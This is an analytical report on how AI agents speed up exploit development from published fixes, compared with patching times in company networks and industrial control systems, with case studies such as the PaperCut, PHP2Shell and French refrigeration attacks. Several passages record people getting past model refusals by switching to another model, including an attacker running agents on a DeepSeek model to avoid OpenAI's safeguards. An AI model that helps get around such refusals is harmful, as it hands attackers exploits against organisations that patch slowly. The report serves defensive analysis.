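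Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14, and a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Administrators who use these ratings to decide which patches to install first are relying on a judgement about human attackers.

### When the fix is only a compiled program

CyberBinGym, a test by Wijayadi and colleagues, covers models from three companies and gives them less help. Agents received compiled versions of a program from before and after the fix, but no source code or advisory. The 100 tasks came from 53 widely used projects, including image viewers, networking tools and cryptography libraries. Agents earned credit for an exploit only if they broke into a running service and read a secret file, and the researchers checked by hand that they hadn't cheated. They too had the safeguards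 switched off for the main experiments.

| Agent and model | Flaws triggered | Flaws exploited | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | $28 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | $15 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | $38 | 5.8 hours |

Including the cost of failed attempts, each working exploit cost about $140 with GPT-5.6 and $250 with Claude Opus 5. The Windows exploits cost far more, but Windows is a harder target. Wijayadi and colleagues also rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, adding standard compiler protections. The model still triggered 15 of the flaws but exploited only 2. Some of the drop in exploits was due to luck and technical problems rather than the protections.

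Single-attempt results also understate what an attacker who keeps trying could do. On a subset of 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 exploited 12% in an average single run and 25% when given three tries.

Of these tests, only CyberBinGym measures how much the patch itself helps. On 20 matched tasks, GPT-5.6 triggered 55% of the flaws when it had only the old program and 90% when it also had the fixed one. The number of exploits it produced rose from 2 to 5. These numbers are small, but the run records are also evidence that the patch helps. In 17 of the 26 successful runs across all models, a difference between the two versions led the agent to the flaw it exploited. In another four, the agent examined the patched flaw, judged it too weak to be useful and looked for a better one in the old program.

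All the flaws were old, and the services belonged to the researchers. Neither laboratory study can show how often attackers do this to real organisations.

### PaperCut: four days' delay and four hours' work

On 27 August 2026, the maker of PaperCut, print-management software common in schools, published an advisory about two flaws. GreyNoise, a firm that watches attackers through a worldwide network of decoy machines, reconstructed how one attacker, probably Russian-speaking, used the advisory.

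The attacker began on the afternoon of 31 August by downloading the advisory and the versions of PaperCut from before and after the patch. AI agents compared the versions and developed exploits, and the attacker built a private network to test them on. Just under four hours after starting, the attacker broke into a real server in Australia. The mass campaign began the next morning. It reached 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September, the attacker had compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

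The agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the safeguards on OpenAI's own models did not apply. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, based on the attacker's recovered project files, describes how the attacker used AI to help manage the campaign as well as write code.

A time-to-exploit table that counted this as the first attack would record four days. As far as anyone knows, the attacker did no work on PaperCut for almost all of that time, so a model that built exploits instantly would have cut the figure by only a few hours. If attackers are slow to start, the published averages may barely move even though AI can shorten the work from weeks to hours.

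The effect of AI is harder to judge here. The attacker searched for other people's exploits before building any, and the podcast listing from SANS (2026), a security training institute, mentions a public PaperCut exploit on 1 September, the day the mass campaign began. An attacker without AI could have used that exploit by then. There is no similar campaign by the same attacker without AI to compare the four hours with.

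### PHP: attacks before the patch

About 70% of the websites whose programming language is known use PHP. In August 2026 researchers found two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over such a site without logging in. The security firm Wiz published a timeline, which Willison (2026) reproduces. Wiz found the first flaw on 19 August with the help of AI models and reported it on 24 August. PHP's developers acknowledged the report on 21 September and then began work on a fix, planned for release on 21 October.

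The flaws did not stay secret until the patch came out. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoy network recorded an attempt to use them on 17 October. On 20 October someone posted details on the forum Hacker News. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that a separate decoy network received its first suspicious request that evening, about 16 hours before the patch. Several public bodies, including French government offices and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, took websites offline until they could install the patch.

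Attempts rose sharply after the release. Cloudflare counted thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours.

Nobody has explained the attempt of 17 October. According to Moses, on Amazon's security blog, it came through a commercial anonymisation service, so Amazon suspects an attacker rather than a researcher. The details may have leaked early, or someone else may have found the flaws independently. Amazon doesn't attribute the attempt to AI and couldn't tell whether the early attempts would have worked on a real website. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI's speed but better evidence about secrecy, which failed some eight weeks after Wiz's discovery, before there was any patch to study.

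### When a rumour is enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, wrote in August 2026 about what happened after posting a fix for an OCaml web library. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Madhavapeddy had posted the fix so that colleagues could review it. Within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's own website was receiving probes for the kind of flaw the fix addressed. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code for fixes.

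That may be right, but the flaw was a common one, and scanners constantly probe websites for common flaws, so one well-timed burst of traffic is at most weak evidence. Even if it is right, the fix was already public, so the probes would show only that attackers read fixes quickly.

The other observation concerns the period before the fix. Madhavapeddy found that an AI agent could locate the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro (Willison, 2026). This direct demonstration covers only one flaw in one library, and the person giving the hint knew the code well, but anyone with a similar hint could repeat it.

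An embargo, the period in which a few people keep a flaw secret while they prepare the fix, has never been perfectly secure, because maintainers, testers and hosting companies all need to know something about it. In the past a vague hint did little harm, because an outsider would have needed days of skilled searching to find the flaw from it. If a vague hint is now enough, each additional person who knows and each additional week of waiting adds more risk than before. PHP's developers took 58 days from report to release, and did not acknowledge the report for the first 28.

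According to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy proposes developing fixes in private, releasing them continuously, and blocking attacks at the network level until users have updated. Private development would hide the fix from programs that monitor public code, but it is awkward for projects that depend on volunteers reviewing each other's work in the open.

### What still limits attackers

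Xiao and colleagues point out that an exploit is only part of an attack. Someone also has to find vulnerable machines, reach them and avoid detection. The PaperCut attacker had some AI agents work on the exploits while others compiled lists of targets from an internet scanning service. AI can therefore speed up other steps of an attack as well as exploit development.

Even so, the attacker collected login details from only 280 of the 440 PaperCut servers it broke into and deeper system secrets from 147, and it gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. Good defences explain part of this. A firewall run by Cloudflare stopped at least one attack outright. GreyNoise also found that the attacker left many victims alone for days, and it isn't clear what the attacker wanted the access for. Where the attacker did gain full control, the work took between 5 and 144 minutes.

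The PHP attacks show a similar gap between attempts and results. SC Media UK summarized the situation in its headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes successful attacks by China-linked hackers, who compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government. That is a tiny number compared with the millions of attempts, although one of those break-ins may matter more than many defaced websites.

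Attackers' lack of time and interest has protected many organisations that patch slowly. Cheap AI agents weaken this protection because an attacker no longer has to choose which of 395 organisations are worth the effort. Network protections, such as making a machine unreachable to outsiders, do not depend on how fast anyone can write an exploit.

### Publishing fixes during a head start

A flaw that only the chosen defenders have found is reasonably safe from attackers with weaker models, but it becomes less safe once its fix is published. Opus 4.8 was publicly available in June 2026, and with safeguards off it could trigger most of the Firefox flaws from their fixes and exploit two. Safeguards will stop some people from using such a model this way, but both Madhavapeddy and the PaperCut attacker got what they needed from DeepSeek.

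A head start can therefore expose an organisation to attack sooner if it installs patches slowly. The hospital in the earlier example took 60 days to install its patch. If attackers built an exploit one day after the patch's release, the hospital would be exposed for 59 days, starting 44 days before attackers had a model as strong as the defenders'.

Holding back the fix would only postpone the problem, because attackers will eventually have models that can find the flaw without it. In CyberBinGym, GPT-5.6 exploited 2 of the 20 matched programs without seeing any patch. Publishing is still better for everyone who installs the fix promptly, but it harms those who can't. They gain nothing from the window until they can patch faster or something else protects their machines.

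The number of fixes makes this harder. Microsoft fixed about 570 flaws in its July 2026 update, 620 in August and a record 972 in September, according to Schneier. Small projects also have more to fix. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, wrote on Hacker News that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month, of which about three-quarters contained something worth fixing.

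GitHub used to assign CVE numbers for rclone in two or three days but now takes three to four weeks, so rclone releases its fixes before the numbers are assigned. An administrator who waits for the CVE entry starts weeks later than an attacker who reads the code. The longer wait will also lower any time-to-exploit figure counted from the CVE date.

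## Patching times in company and government networks

When attackers can build an exploit within hours of a fix, an organisation's safety depends mainly on how soon it installs the fix. The most widely quoted figures on this come from a yearly study of break-ins by the telecommunications company Verizon. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers the year to October 2025 and draws on more than 13,000 organisations' records of patching known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), meaning flaws on CISA's list.

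CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* quotes three patching measures from the study, all of which got worse. The median time to fully patch a known exploited vulnerability (KEV) rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully patched 26% of their KEVs, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median number they had to patch rose from 11 to 16. Exploited flaws also became attackers' most common way in, accounting for 31% of known entry points, up from 20% the year before.

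The 43-day median presumably covers only the 26% of KEVs that organisations fully patched, because a median for all KEVs would require at least half to be fully patched. Some of the others were probably just new, since CISA adds flaws to its list all year. Even so, the drop from 38% to 26% in the share fully patched probably matters more than the 11-day rise in the median.

### How 9 days and 43 days can both be right

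Verizon got much of its patching data from Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing flaws. A competitor also contributed data, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* gives a median of only 9 days from detection to closure for flaws on the same list in the same year.

Qualys counts instances, and an instance is one flaw on one machine. Verizon appears to count a flaw as patched only once an organisation has patched it on every machine. Suppose a company has 100 vulnerable laptops and patches 50 of them by day 9, another 45 by day 30 and the last five on day 43. The median time to patch an instance is 9 days, but the flaw takes 43 days to patch fully. If the company loses track of one laptop, the median stays at 9 days, but the flaw counts among the 74% that organisations have not fully patched. In the same way,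 Qualys can record 91% of instances as closed while Verizon finds that organisations fully patched only 26% of KEVs.

Counting instances also gives most of the weight to laptops and desktop computers, because companies have so many of them. Qualys looked separately at 52 well-documented flaws and found that the median patching time for these machines was consistently under 14 days. For servers and network equipment it was often months, including 125 days for a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software and 232 days for one in the system that runs Cisco's routers. A laptop can restart overnight without bothering anyone, but restarting a router may cut off a whole office, so administrators test the update first and then wait for an agreed maintenance slot.

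### The survival curve

Qualys' survival curve counts unpatched instances, which avoids the main fault of both medians. The curve starts on the day CISA lists a flaw. Each year in the table runs from November to October, so "2025" ends in October 2025.

| Share of instances still open | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days after listing | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 days | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
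| 91 days | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 days | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 days | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| All instances | 68.7 million | 120.8 million | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |

Patching improved until 2024, then fell back to roughly its 2023 level. The foreword to the Qualys report says the share of vulnerabilities still open at day 30 worsened, but this is true only compared with 2024. The share was higher still in 2022, although Qualys warns that CISA's list was new then and organisations were just getting used to it.

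Qualys treats the 9% of instances still open at the end of the 2025 curve, about 47 million, as permanently stuck, but its 2024 data cast doubt on this. Of the 15.1 million 2024 instances open at day 364, 10.7 million were still open when data collection ended, so organisations patched almost a third after more than a year. The 2025 instances have had less time to be patched. Qualys also concedes that it did not observe every flaw for a full year. If it counted the recent ones as open at day 364, some of the 47 million may have been open for only a few months.

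Most of the danger still comes from machines that are patched late. Qualys illustrates this with Follina, a 2022 flaw that let attackers take over a Windows computer through a Word document. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines. Counting each day that each machine stayed unpatched, it had about 6,200 days of exposure in the first 23 days after disclosure and 14,600 in the rest of the year. About 70% of that total therefore came after the first 23 days.

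### Has human-run patching reached a limit?

According to Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Verizon suggested that these data might be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast staff can go when they have to assess each flaw, get approval and wait for a maintenance slot. The best evidence for such a limit is that the share of instances still open a week after detection stayed between 58% and 63% in all four years, despite better tools and more pressure from regulators. Qualys adds that the median closing time held at 9 days while the number of instances grew almost eightfold. It concludes that defenders are working as fast as before but have too much to do, and that only automation can help. Qualys sells such automation, and its report recommends its products by name.

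Part of the problem is that instances are a poor measure of work. An administrator who sends one update to 10,000 laptops closes 10,000 instances, and a monthly Windows update fixes many flaws at once. Between 2024 and 2025 the number of instances rose by 78%, while the number of KEVs at the median organisation in Verizon's study rose by 45%. Organisations also closed 480 million instances in 2025, 68% more than the 285 million they closed in 2024, which is hard to explain if they had already reached their limit.

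The steady 9-day median leaves out instances that are still unpatched, so it doesn't prove that patching speed held up. Qualys criticises other people's averages for the same omission. With the unpatched instances included, half of the total was patched by roughly day 12 after listing in 2024 and day 17 in 2025. Both figures are interpolated between points on the curve.

Much of the extra delay in 2025 seems to have come before detection, when organisations didn't yet know that a particular machine had the flaw. A week after CISA listed a flaw, the share of open instances was 8 percentage points higher in 2025 than in 2024, but a week after a scanner detected the flaw, it was only 2 points higher. This suggests that overworked administrators weren't the main cause, since the delay they cause should come mostly after detection. More frequent scans and a better inventory might shorten the delay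 before detection without any change to how people install patches, though some late detections may be of machines that joined the network later.

Qualys' recommendation to automate patching is better supported for laptops and desktops. Microsoft's automatic service typically offers a Windows patch to 90% of enrolled devices within a week, while the organisations in Qualys' data close about 40% of vulnerability instances in the week after detection. Qualys doesn't expect the same for servers and firewalls, where it recommends mitigations such as blocking traffic or isolating the machine until staff can install the patch. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's study, has also warned that it is too easy to ask why people can't just patch faster.

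### Why Moody's gets 87 days

The credit-rating agency Moody's found much slower patching. *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (Moody's, 2026) gives a median patching time of 87 days for KEVs, 107 for other flaws, and 59 for KEVs used in ransomware attacks. In October, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the first two medians from a newer Moody's report. Both Moody's reports used the same data, which the security-rating firm Bitsight had collected by February 2026, so the October figures don't cover patching since then. Moody's cautions that patching times may have changed.

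| Median | One case is | Clock starts | Clock stops | Unpatched cases included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys, 9 days | A KEV on one machine | Detection by a scanner | Closure on that machine | No |
| Verizon, 43 days | A KEV across an organisation | Detection | Full patching | Apparently not |
| Moody's, 87 days | A KEV visible from the internet | First detection from outside | Bitsight no longer sees it | Yes |

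The gap is probably due mainly to the kinds of machines measured. Bitsight scans organisations from the outside, so it sees web servers, firewalls and remote-access gateways but few of the laptops that companies patch fastest. A median of 87 days is not unusually long for such machines, given that Qualys found 125 days for WebLogic and 232 for Cisco's routers. Moody's also covers a different group, about 9,500 companies, banks and public bodies that issue debt. In addition, Bitsight can recognise only about 35% of KEVs.

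The start date has the opposite effect. Both clocks start at detection, but Bitsight often needs days or weeks to develop a test that can detect a new flaw from outside, so Moody's clock tends to start late. Poireault's article describes the 87 days as running from disclosure, which makes patching look faster than it was. The end date may also shorten the figure. Moody's treats a flaw as fixed if Bitsight hasn't seen it for 15 days, so a flaw would also count as fixed if the owner put the server behind a firewall without patching it.

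Including the unpatched cases then pushes the median back up. Nobody has published enough detail to say how much each of these differences contributes to the 44-day gap between Verizon's and Moody's figures.

Measured patching times depend heavily on which cases are included. Bitsight's earlier *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) put the median at 175 days for KEVs and 621 days for other flaws, while Moody's put the median for other flaws at 107 days. Organisations are unlikely to have become that much faster in two years, especially as Verizon's and Qualys' data show no similar change. Most of the difference probably arises because Moody's included only flaws that Bitsight first detected in the previous two years, and only at organisations with credit ratings.

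Moody's also compared patching with later break-ins, which none of the other studies did. Industries in which more organisations had a KEV visible for at least 45 days later had more incidents, but an industry's median patching time had no clear relationship with its incidents. Moody's explains that attackers need only one weak machine, so a few forgotten ones can matter more than the typical patching speed. In an average month of 2025, close to 40% of organisations had a KEV that had been visible for at least 45 days, and over a quarter had one that had been visible for a year.

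The link between old KEVs and break-ins may partly reflect the size of the organisation. Old KEVs turned up at 78% of the organisations with the largest internet-facing networks and at 7% of those with the smallest, and large organisations attract more attacks anyway. Large organisations were no slower to patch, but they have more machines to overlook.

### Do deadlines make organisations patch faster?

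The US government has ordered its agencies to patch faster. A 2019 CISA directive covered internet-facing federal systems, and a 2021 directive created the KEV list and set a deadline for each flaw on it. The deadlines ranged from a week to six months, according to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*, and Moody's gives 21 days as the usual one. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for being late.

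Bitsight's 2024 study is the best available evidence on whether this worked. Organisations of all kinds fixed only 40% of KEVs by CISA's deadline, but the agencies bound by the deadline were 63% more likely than others to fix them. This suggests that binding deadlines help, but doesn't prove it, because CISA also scans the agencies' systems, and the agencies may have patched faster than other organisations even before the rules existed.

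Flaws on the KEV list seem to get patched faster even where the deadline is not binding. Organisations fixed critical flaws on the list 2.6 times as fast as other critical flaws, although most of these organisations had no legal duty to do so. The list made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws, so administrators apparently use it to speed up work they already consider urgent.

CISA (2026) combined and revised the two sets of rules in June, in Binding Operational Directive 26-04. The deadline now depends on four questions. Is the flaw on the KEV list? Can the public reach the machine from the internet? Can attackers automate the whole attack? And does the attack give them total control? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations of answers, which reduce to these:

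| Which answers are "yes" | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| Any two, except automation with total control | 14 days |
| KEV list only | 14 days |
| Public exposure only, automation only, or automation with total control | 60 days |
| Total control only, or none | Next major upgrade of the machine |

If a flaw in the three-day group is on the KEV list and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in.

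The directive can require a fix within three days even if nobody has attacked the flaw, as long as the machine is exposed and an attacker could automate a complete takeover. This is useful for flaws that defenders find with AI, because agencies don't have to wait until someone is attacked. The longer deadlines are riskier because they depend on a judgement about what attackers can automate, and Claude Mythos Preview has already exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft rated unlikely to be exploited.

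Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive, so there are no results yet. CISA argues that agencies can patch the worst flaws faster if they stop hurrying over the rest. At one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV list, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today.

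Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA & Comply with CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) is more optimistic, because most high-risk instances are on ordinary laptops and desktops, which suit automated patching. That doesn't answer Beardsley's doubt, since four of the five combinations that lead to a three-day deadline involve a machine that the public can reach. Such machines are more often servers and network equipment, which take months to patch. Of all KEV instances in Qualys' 2025 data, 68% were still open a week after listing.

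Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that an agency can sometimes get more time to patch a machine by taking it off the internet. By CERT/CC's table, this extends the deadline for an unexploited flaw that allows automated takeover from 3 days to 60. If a flaw that allows automated takeover is on the KEV list, the deadline stays at 3 days. The accompanying guidance is stricter than the directive and recommends that agencies save evidence of any break-in and install critical patches within 24 hours of a KEV listing.

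Even a deadline of a few days can come late if it is set only once a flaw is listed. CISA gave agencies until Thursday 29 October to deal with the PHP flaws described earlier (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). The deadline fell eight days after the patch and twelve days after the first recorded attempt to use the flaws.

### What defenders did with a two-month lead

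The WannaCry worm of 2017 is the best-known case in which defenders had a patch well before a major attack. Microsoft released the patch on 14 March, and the worm struck on 12 May, 59 days later. It encrypted files, demanded payment, and spread between Windows computers without anyone clicking on anything. The UK's National Audit Office later found that it disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals.

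The number of trusts still vulnerable after 59 days could be higher or lower than 81. Not all of the 81 had failed to patch. The Audit Office counted 37 with infected computers, while the other 44 were disrupted without being infected, in some cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. Some trusts outside the 81 may also have been unpatched, since a security researcher stopped the worm from spreading on the first day by registering a web address that it checked before running.

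NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, warned the trusts in March to install the patch, and again in late April after the stolen exploit had appeared online. All the infected organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, and most of the infected machines had a supported version for which the patch was free. The health department had no formal way of checking whether trusts had followed the advice. In this respect, the trusts were under even less pressure than US agencies later were under the 2021 directive.

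More recent cases look similar. Attackers first used the WebLogic flaw 71 days after its disclosure in 2023. The median instance took 125 days to close, so more than half were still open when the attacks began. Defenders had 70 days before attackers used a flaw in the file-unpacking program UnRAR, but took 178 days on average to close it.

Qualys compared the average closing time with the date of the first attack for its 52 well-documented flaws, and attackers were faster in 88% of cases. This comparison is too harsh on defenders because it includes 29 flaws that attackers had exploited by the day of disclosure, before anyone could have patched in response, and because Qualys chose flaws with complete records, which tend to be the notorious ones. For about six of the other 23, organisations closed the average instance before the first known attack. Many individual organisations would have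 patched in time even where the average was too slow.

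## Patching times in industrial control systems

Industrial control systems (ICS), also called operational technology (OT), are the computers that run physical processes such as power, water, refrigeration and manufacturing. Plants usually patch these systems more slowly than offices patch laptops, because a bad update can stop production, spoil goods or endanger people. Zscaler's *The Fix Has Been Out for a Year* gives the example of food and drug makers, which may have to throw away a whole batch if an update fails.

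### Why a plant waits

The controller that runs a water company's pumps repeatedly reads its sensors, runs a program and adjusts the pumps. Rajput, Doumanidis and Maniatakos explain in *ICSPatch* (2022) that patching such a device usually involves restarting it, and that it can't control anything while it restarts. Plants therefore tend to patch controllers during planned shutdowns, which may be months apart.

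The patch has to be ready before the shutdown. The supplier normally writes it, since the plant rarely has the source code. If the flaw is in a third-party component such as Windows, the supplier also has to check that its own software still works with the corrected version. The plant's engineers then test the patch away from the live process. SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns* reports on a 2024 survey of 150 executives by the security firm TXOne, in which 41% of organisations held off until the supplier supported the patch, 55% tested it first and nearly 60% installed it during planned downtime. If testing isn't finished by the shutdown, the plant has to wait for the next one to install the patch.

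Safety rules may also require a plant to repeat its safety checks before restarting if an update changes certified equipment. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) lists supplier-certified configurations among the things a plant has to weigh against patching quickly.

Some equipment never gets a patch, because plants keep it longer than the supplier supports it. The Danish manufacturer Danfoss stopped updating two of its refrigeration controllers in 2016 and 2021, according to Novaknown's *Hackers Cooked French Supermarket Fridges Through Controllers Danfoss Stopped Patching Years Ago* (2026). French supermarkets were still using both in October 2026.

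Rajput and colleagues tried to remove the need for a restart by changing the controller's program in memory while it runs. Their method found and fixed the flaws in all 24 test programs they had written, with almost no delay to the process. It can't guarantee that a patch is correct, though, so engineers would still have to check it on a test controller. It also covers only the program that runs the process, not the controller's other software.

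### What the industrial figures measure

In TXOne's survey, 85% of organisations did not patch regularly, and most installed patches quarterly or less often. The sample is small, and the executives surveyed may not know exactly what their engineers do. The survey also measured how often plants patch, not how long a given flaw stays unpatched.

A rough conversion is possible if patches become ready at random times between shutdowns and the plant installs them at the next one:

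| Planned shutdown | Average wait if the patch is ready at once | Average wait with 30 days of approval and testing first | Chance of a shutdown within 24 days, if the patch is ready at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 15 days | 45 days | 80% |
| Every quarter | 46 days | 76 days | 26% |
| Every year | 183 days | 213 days | 7% |

The 30-day figure is invented, but it shows why more frequent shutdowns alone would not let a plant patch as quickly as an office. A four-month head start for defenders would include at least one quarterly shutdown but would have only a one-in-three chance of including a yearly one.

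The last column uses 24 days because Dragos, an industrial security firm, found that to be the median time from disclosure to a public exploit in 2025 (summarised by Sivesind, 2026, in *OT/ICS Report*). The median presumably covers only flaws for which someone published an exploit, and it measures the time until publication rather than until an attack. Attackers often have to get through a company's office network before reaching a controller, which gives many plants more than 24 days to patch.

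Dragos also found that 26% of advisories offered no patch. That was probably the status when Dragos checked each advisory, and some suppliers will have released a fix later. Dragos put only 3% of flaws in its "Now" category, for flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, so an engineer at a plant that can shut down only once a quarter could fix the most urgent ones first.

This works only if someone notices the attacks. Dragos reports that fewer than 10% of industrial networks have any monitoring, and that 30% of the incidents it investigated in 2025 began with only a suspicion that something was wrong. In most of those cases, nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. First-attack dates are therefore even less reliable for industrial equipment than for office software.

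New flaws are also hard to keep up with. Forescout (2026), another security firm, counted 508 CISA advisories on industrial products in 2025, covering 2,155 flaws, though a single plant has only a small fraction of those products. Forescout also tracked flaws announced directly by suppliers and national response teams. Only 22% of those from 2025 had a CISA advisory, down from 58% in 2024. A plant that relies on CISA's advisories would learn of the others late or not at all.

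None of these figures is a time-to-patch comparable to the 9, 43 and 87 days for company networks. The company figures come from regular scans, but plants are warier of scanning because it can disrupt old equipment. In *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems*, Parsons quotes a survey in which 47% of industrial security teams looked for flaws by passively monitoring network traffic. Huff and colleagues write that most organisations struggle even to keep a full list of their industrial equipment, and that earlier measurements of industrial patching showed slow and uneven progress.

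From outside, researchers can count only the unpatched devices that are connected to the public internet. Owners who connect them are probably less careful than average, so these counts are likely to make industrial patching look worse than it is.

### Alternatives to a patch on CISA's list

If a plant can't install a patch for months, it needs another way to block attacks. Huff and colleagues checked how often suppliers offer one. Eight analysts read the supplier's advisory for each of the 1,391 flaws on CISA's KEV list as of August 2025.

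| What the supplier's advisory offers besides a patch | Share of the list |
|---|---|
| Specific steps that a plant could carry out | 13.4% |
| Only general advice | 5.0% |
| No workaround or mitigation | 70.4% |
| There is no advisory | 11.3% |

They also estimated, from product types rather than a count of real equipment, that 65.4% of the flaws could plausibly turn up in a plant. An AI model sorted the products into categories, and a category counted if plants commonly use that kind of software. Web browsers count, for example, because engineers' and operators' computers usually have one. Only two flaws on the list were in products classed as industrial control software.

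Most of the patching figures for company networks are based on the same list, so they provide very little information about controllers. They are more relevant to the Windows computers and firewalls around the controllers.

The 13.4% is a share of the whole list, including flaws that no plant would have, so the figure for industrial sites alone could differ. It also counts only the defences that suppliers wrote down, and others may exist. Huff and colleagues worked out 252 defences for 198 of the flaws, based on how each attack works. The most common was to divide the network so that an attacker can't reach the vulnerable machine. They judged how well each defence would work but did not test any in a plant, so their work mainly shows that suppliers could offer far more alternatives than they do.

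### The attacks on supermarket refrigeration

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers broke into unpatched, easily reached refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets and heated fridges and freezers to around 50°C. They hit about 700 stores, according to *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026). The head of one chain, Intermarché, put the losses at tens of millions of euros in a single day. *Frostbitten in France* (Ellzey, 2026) also mentions fires.

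Many of the controllers came from Danfoss, whose AK-SM 800A model had several publicly known flaws. Danfoss fixed one set, which the Dutch volunteer group DIVD had handled in 2023, in version 3.3. It later fixed a login bypass in March 2025 and two more flaws in version 4.3.1, for which it lists an advisory dated 1 August 2025. The security firm Claroty, which had reported the three newer flaws, described them publicly on 9 August 2026 in *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food*.

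If the attackers used the newer flaws, the time-to-exploit was 436 days from the last patch, or 63 days from Claroty's article. The defenders still weren't ready, although the attack was slow by the usual measures.

It is less certain that the attackers used the three flaws. Two days after the attack, Doriane (2026) wrote in *Refrigeration as Critical Infrastructure* that nobody had confirmed any of them as the way in. Novaknown links to a briefing in which Danfoss reportedly saw no connection with Claroty's findings. Later evidence suggests that the attackers did use them. In November the French security firm Sekoia, which had investigated the attacks and run decoy controllers, published its analysis as *The Cold Chain on Fire: Unpatched Danfoss controllers exploited*. *Danfoss AK-SM 800A*, by the Swiss hosting firm Cyberdine Systems, adds that CISA has reported attacks through Danfoss flaws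 from 2023 and 2025.

Danfoss said that most of the affected controllers were either old models without updates or newer ones running outdated software. It didn't say how many were of each kind, so there is no way to tell how many stores could have protected themselves by patching.

The internet-scanning firm Censys counted 1,825 Danfoss control panels in France that anyone could reach from the internet on 11 October. According to Poireault's news article *France* (2026), 74% of them were unpatched, running a version older than 4.3.1 more than 14 months after 4.3.1 came out. The shares in Poland, Romania and Belgium were slightly higher. In company networks, by comparison, 9% of KEV instances were still open after a year.

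The 74% figure is one of the few direct measurements of industrial patching, but it covers only one product and only owners who had left it exposed. Doriane notes that the panel alone doesn't identify the controller behind it, so some of the panels may have belonged to old models that can't run version 4.3.1.

Unlike the water company in the earlier example, supermarkets often have outside contractors install and maintain their controllers, and their own security staff may never deal with the equipment. The contractors like to reach a controller from any web browser because it saves them a trip to the store and the trouble of setting up a protected connection. Patching may have been slow partly because nobody thought it was their job.

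### Three days of disconnecting

On 12 October, the French government's response team, CERT-FR, published the alert *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026). It recommended disconnecting the controllers or restricting who could reach them. It mentioned patches only in the clean-up steps for controllers that attackers might already have entered, as something to install after a factory reset.

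Owners acted quickly. The number of exposed panels in France fell to 1,781 on 12 October and 537 on 14 October, a drop of 71% in three days. About 1,290 panels were no longer exposed, nearly three times the number that had been running a fixed version after 14 months.

Censys concluded that owners were disconnecting their controllers rather than patching them. If many had patched, the share of panels on a fixed version would have grown, but patched and unpatched panels disappeared at about the same rate, 70%. This is good evidence that few owners patched panels that stayed online in that time. Some owners may still have patched their controllers after disconnecting them, when Censys could no longer see them.

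Disconnecting was faster partly because it avoids most of the steps that delay a patch. Doriane found that many stores had probably exposed the controller through a setting on their internet router. Someone can delete that setting in minutes, without a restart or the supplier's approval, and the fridges keep running. Disconnecting works equally well for models that no longer get updates. However, the contractor loses remote access, so some owners may reconnect the controller later. CERT-FR's milder option, allowing access only from trusted addresses, avoids that problem.

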